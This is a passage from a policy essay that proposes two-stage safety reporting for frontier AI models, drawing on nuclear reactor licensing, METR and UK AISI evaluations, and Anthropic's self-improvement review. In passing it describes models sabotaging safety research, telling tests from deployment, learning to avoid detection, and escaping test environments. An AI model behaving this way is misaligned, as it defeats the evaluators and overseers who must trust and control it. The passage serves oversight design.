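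More realistic tests can make it harder for models to tell that they are being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated deployment as research assistants inside an AI company. With the more realistic setup, the models did little better than chance at telling the simulation from real deployment. This study, by a government institute, covered one kind of task, and evaluators would need to build equally convincing settings for hacking or biology.

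METR doubts that testing a finished model can establish how risky it is. If a future model showed much less bad behaviour than Sol, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection. To find out, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, including records of how it trained the model and what its monitors had caught. Keeping good records during training therefore makes the late assessment more accurate, so early and late work don't always compete.

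#### An eleven-week investigation

Anthropic gave METR much more time in the autumn of 2026. The question was whether AI had sped up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one, a point at which Anthropic plans stronger security and monitoring. Anthropic's August risk report stated that the company didn't believe its models had reached this point. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that Anthropic then invited METR to examine the claim. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.)

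On 5 November, METR published its best guess that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. But the range extends well below two, so someone could disagree with her based on the same result.

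The August and November conclusions may both have been right when written, because the models had changed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's evidence included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up in benchmark scores from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, so an assessment limited to released models would have missed some of the acceleration.

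METR had questioned Anthropic's reasoning on the subject before. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. That report covered a finished model, Claude Opus 4.6, so having a finished model to test doesn't guarantee a sound argument about it.

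Four METR researchers spent the 11 weeks at Anthropic, so the investigation took up to 44 person-weeks, about a year's work for one specialist. Few models will get that much outside attention. Late assessment still provides the best available evidence on most questions about a finished model, but outside testing usually lasts only two to five weeks, which is too short to justify discarding earlier evidence.

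### Nuclear licensing's two safety reports

American nuclear regulators have long licensed reactors in two stages. A company that wants to build a reactor must submit a preliminary safety analysis report to get a construction permit. Before it can operate the plant, it must submit a final safety analysis report and get an operating licence. The table compares the two reports under the latest rules for advanced reactors, set out in eCFR's *Contents of applications for construction permits; technical information* and *Contents of applications for operating licenses; technical information*.

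| Subject | Preliminary report | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A preliminary design, which may have undeveloped parts | The completed design, with any changes made during construction |
| Unproven safety features | A plan for research, analysis or tests | Evidence that the features work |
| Emergencies | Preliminary plans | Full plans, normally with certificates from local authorities |
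| Security | How the site allows for adequate protection | Detailed plans for physical security and cybersecurity |
| Staff | The applicant's technical qualifications | Staffing and training programmes |

Under the older rule that FindLaw reproduces, the regulator can leave technical questions for the final report only if they "can reasonably be left for later consideration". The company must describe how it will answer any open safety questions that need research, and the regulator must have reasonable assurance that the company will answer them by the time construction ends. The construction permit doesn't count as approval of any safety feature unless the company asks for that approval and receives it. This makes it harder to treat the permit as proof that the plant is safe to run.

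#### What one early review cost

TerraPower went through the first stage with Kemmerer 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. The company applied for a permit in March 2024, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authorised it in March 2026 (NRC, 2026). TerraPower hadn't asked the NRC to approve any design feature, and the NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) confirms that staff made no finding on the safety of any.

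An independent advisory committee supported the permit but listed matters that would need special attention before the plant could operate, including sodium fires, earthquakes and proof that the passive cooling would work. TerraPower also revised its preliminary report in October 2025 and supplemented it in November, while officials were still reviewing it.

The NRC had estimated that the review would take $4 million of contractors' work and 27,000 staff hours, or 15 years of one person's time at 1,800 hours a year, excluding hearings. Staff finished the safety review in 18 months instead of the planned 27 (World Nuclear News, *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*) and 11% under budget (Department of Energy, *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower’s Natrium Advanced Reactor*).

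For a reactor, this review is worth the money. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, the estimated review would cost about $12 million, while Power Magazine puts the federal support available to the project at up to $2 billion. TerraPower expects to complete the plant in 2030, so it has years to answer the questions the first review left open.

#### Where the comparison fails

The same process would be too slow for frontier models and would require too many reviewers. In the earlier timetable, the developer goes from the start of pre-training to release in 210 days, less than half the time the NRC needed for its first review. If the AI Office spent 27,000 hours on each of the 15 to 45 early reports it might receive in a year, it would need 225 to 675 full-time reviewers.

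A nuclear regulator can safely leave many questions until later because an unfinished reactor without fuel can't melt down. But a half-trained model can already escape from a test environment, and someone can steal its weights, so an early report on a model has to settle some of those questions, such as whether the network is secure.

A reactor's engineers also decide in advance what each part should do and then test whether it does, so TerraPower can promise to show that its cooling system meets a stated requirement. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. They can promise to test for unexpected abilities, but they can't specify those abilities beforehand.

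The legal effect was different too. TerraPower needed permission to build, while Measure II.9.2 would only have required a developer to send information.

#### Money and momentum

The comparison is more useful for showing how an early decision can influence a later one. In a 1961 case about a reactor on Lake Erie, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a provisional construction permit that left the final safety finding until later. Justice William Douglas dissented, fearing that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side when the regulator made the final decision.

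To address this tradeoff, an early licensing memo in the NRC's archive suggests interim reviews before the company commits money to features whose safety is in doubt and that would be hard to correct later. If a review found a serious problem, the regulator could suspend the permit or limit further spending on that part of the plant. AI developers could likewise schedule reviews just before they start a large run or connect a model to new systems, when changing course is still easy.

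The United States later added a route that relies more on early decisions. In 1989, the NRC introduced combined licences and approvals of standard designs, partly to resolve safety questions sooner. eCFR's *Contents of applications; technical information in final safety analysis report* requires a company to include a final safety analysis report in its application for a combined licence. The 1989 rule also restricted hearings after construction by requiring challengers to first present evidence that the plant failed one of the criteria in its licence, according to an NRC document on the rule.

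This protects a company from having to reopen settled questions about a finished plant, and it makes some sense for a design that regulators already know well. It would be a bad approach for AI, because officials would rely on an early judgement about a system whose abilities could still change, and would have less freedom to revise that judgement after seeing the evidence.

### Designing a report in two stages

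A regulator that wanted an early report could avoid much of the loss in later accuracy by designing the report carefully. The most important step is probably to make developers state their uncertainty in numbers. In the invented example, a model the forecast cleared still has about a 9% chance of being dangerous, and a flagged model has a 47% chance. Reading "9%" gives evaluators a reason to keep looking that "no significant risk found" would not.

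An early judgement should also have an expiry date. In November 2025, METR concluded that further development from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would pose low risk for the threats it had studied if trends held over the next six months, but it couldn't rule out a significant break in the trend, for instance from a new algorithm. By the time OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later, that period had ended and METR had done a new evaluation. A very wide forecast, such as a time horizon between 13 and 11,400 hours, will rarely be wrong, but it is too imprecise to plan around.

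#### A narrow early scope

The early report should cover the decisions that the developer is about to make. It should assess whether the developer can protect the weights, contain its tests and monitor the model well enough for the next stage, and whether the model could become capable enough before the next report to need stronger precautions. The developer would leave refusals, product safeguards and the overall decision on release to the final report.

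If the developer narrows the report's scope to exclude all forecasts, the report can't help the developer decide which models need extra precautions. It can still show that standing precautions are in place, but it is worth producing only if that smaller benefit justifies the effort.

#### Confidentiality without a veto

Developers will write more openly about security gaps if competitors and thieves can't read the report. A private early report may also reduce anchoring, since managers who have told the public that a model is safe will find it more embarrassing to change their minds. But secrecy makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's November report as proprietary, and one sceptic of rapid self-improvement complained that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked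 out. Should they be?* (2026)

Nuclear regulators keep sensitive information out of the public version of a document, as the NRC did with TerraPower's application, which its reviewers saw in full. An AI regulator could do the same and publish the redacted early report with the final one, so that outsiders can check how accurate the forecasts were. The regulator would first need the secure facilities that Brundage found lacking.

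The developer should be able to remove secrets from an assessment, but not conclusions it dislikes. In June, OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about Sol that depended on non-public information. METR says there was an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that the review did not lead METR to change any conclusions. That worked, but a regulator shouldn't have to depend on an informal understanding.

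#### Revision that someone has to do

OpenAI already reports on some models in stages. It published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when it gave the models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. It published the main card 13 days later. Both cards came at the end of development. A regulator could also require one earlier report, an update before staff first rely on the model, and another as soon as anyone finds a significant new danger.

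Under the nuclear rules, a company that left safety questions open at the construction stage must show in its final report that it has resolved them. An AI developer could likewise list in its final report every open question from the early report and give the new evidence on each. It shouldn't be able to answer a question by copying its earlier forecast. Feakins and colleagues would probably want a single document that grows throughout development, because they criticise proposals to split a safety case into separate pieces for stages such as pre-training.

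To limit anchoring, the late evaluators could start with the early list of risks and open questions but not the early probabilities. They would read those probabilities only after recording their own results, and would then have to explain any large difference. In the invented example, if this limited the fall in the late test's catch rate to 5 points, the loss from anchoring would be 0.27 units, less than half of the early report's advantage over standing precautions.
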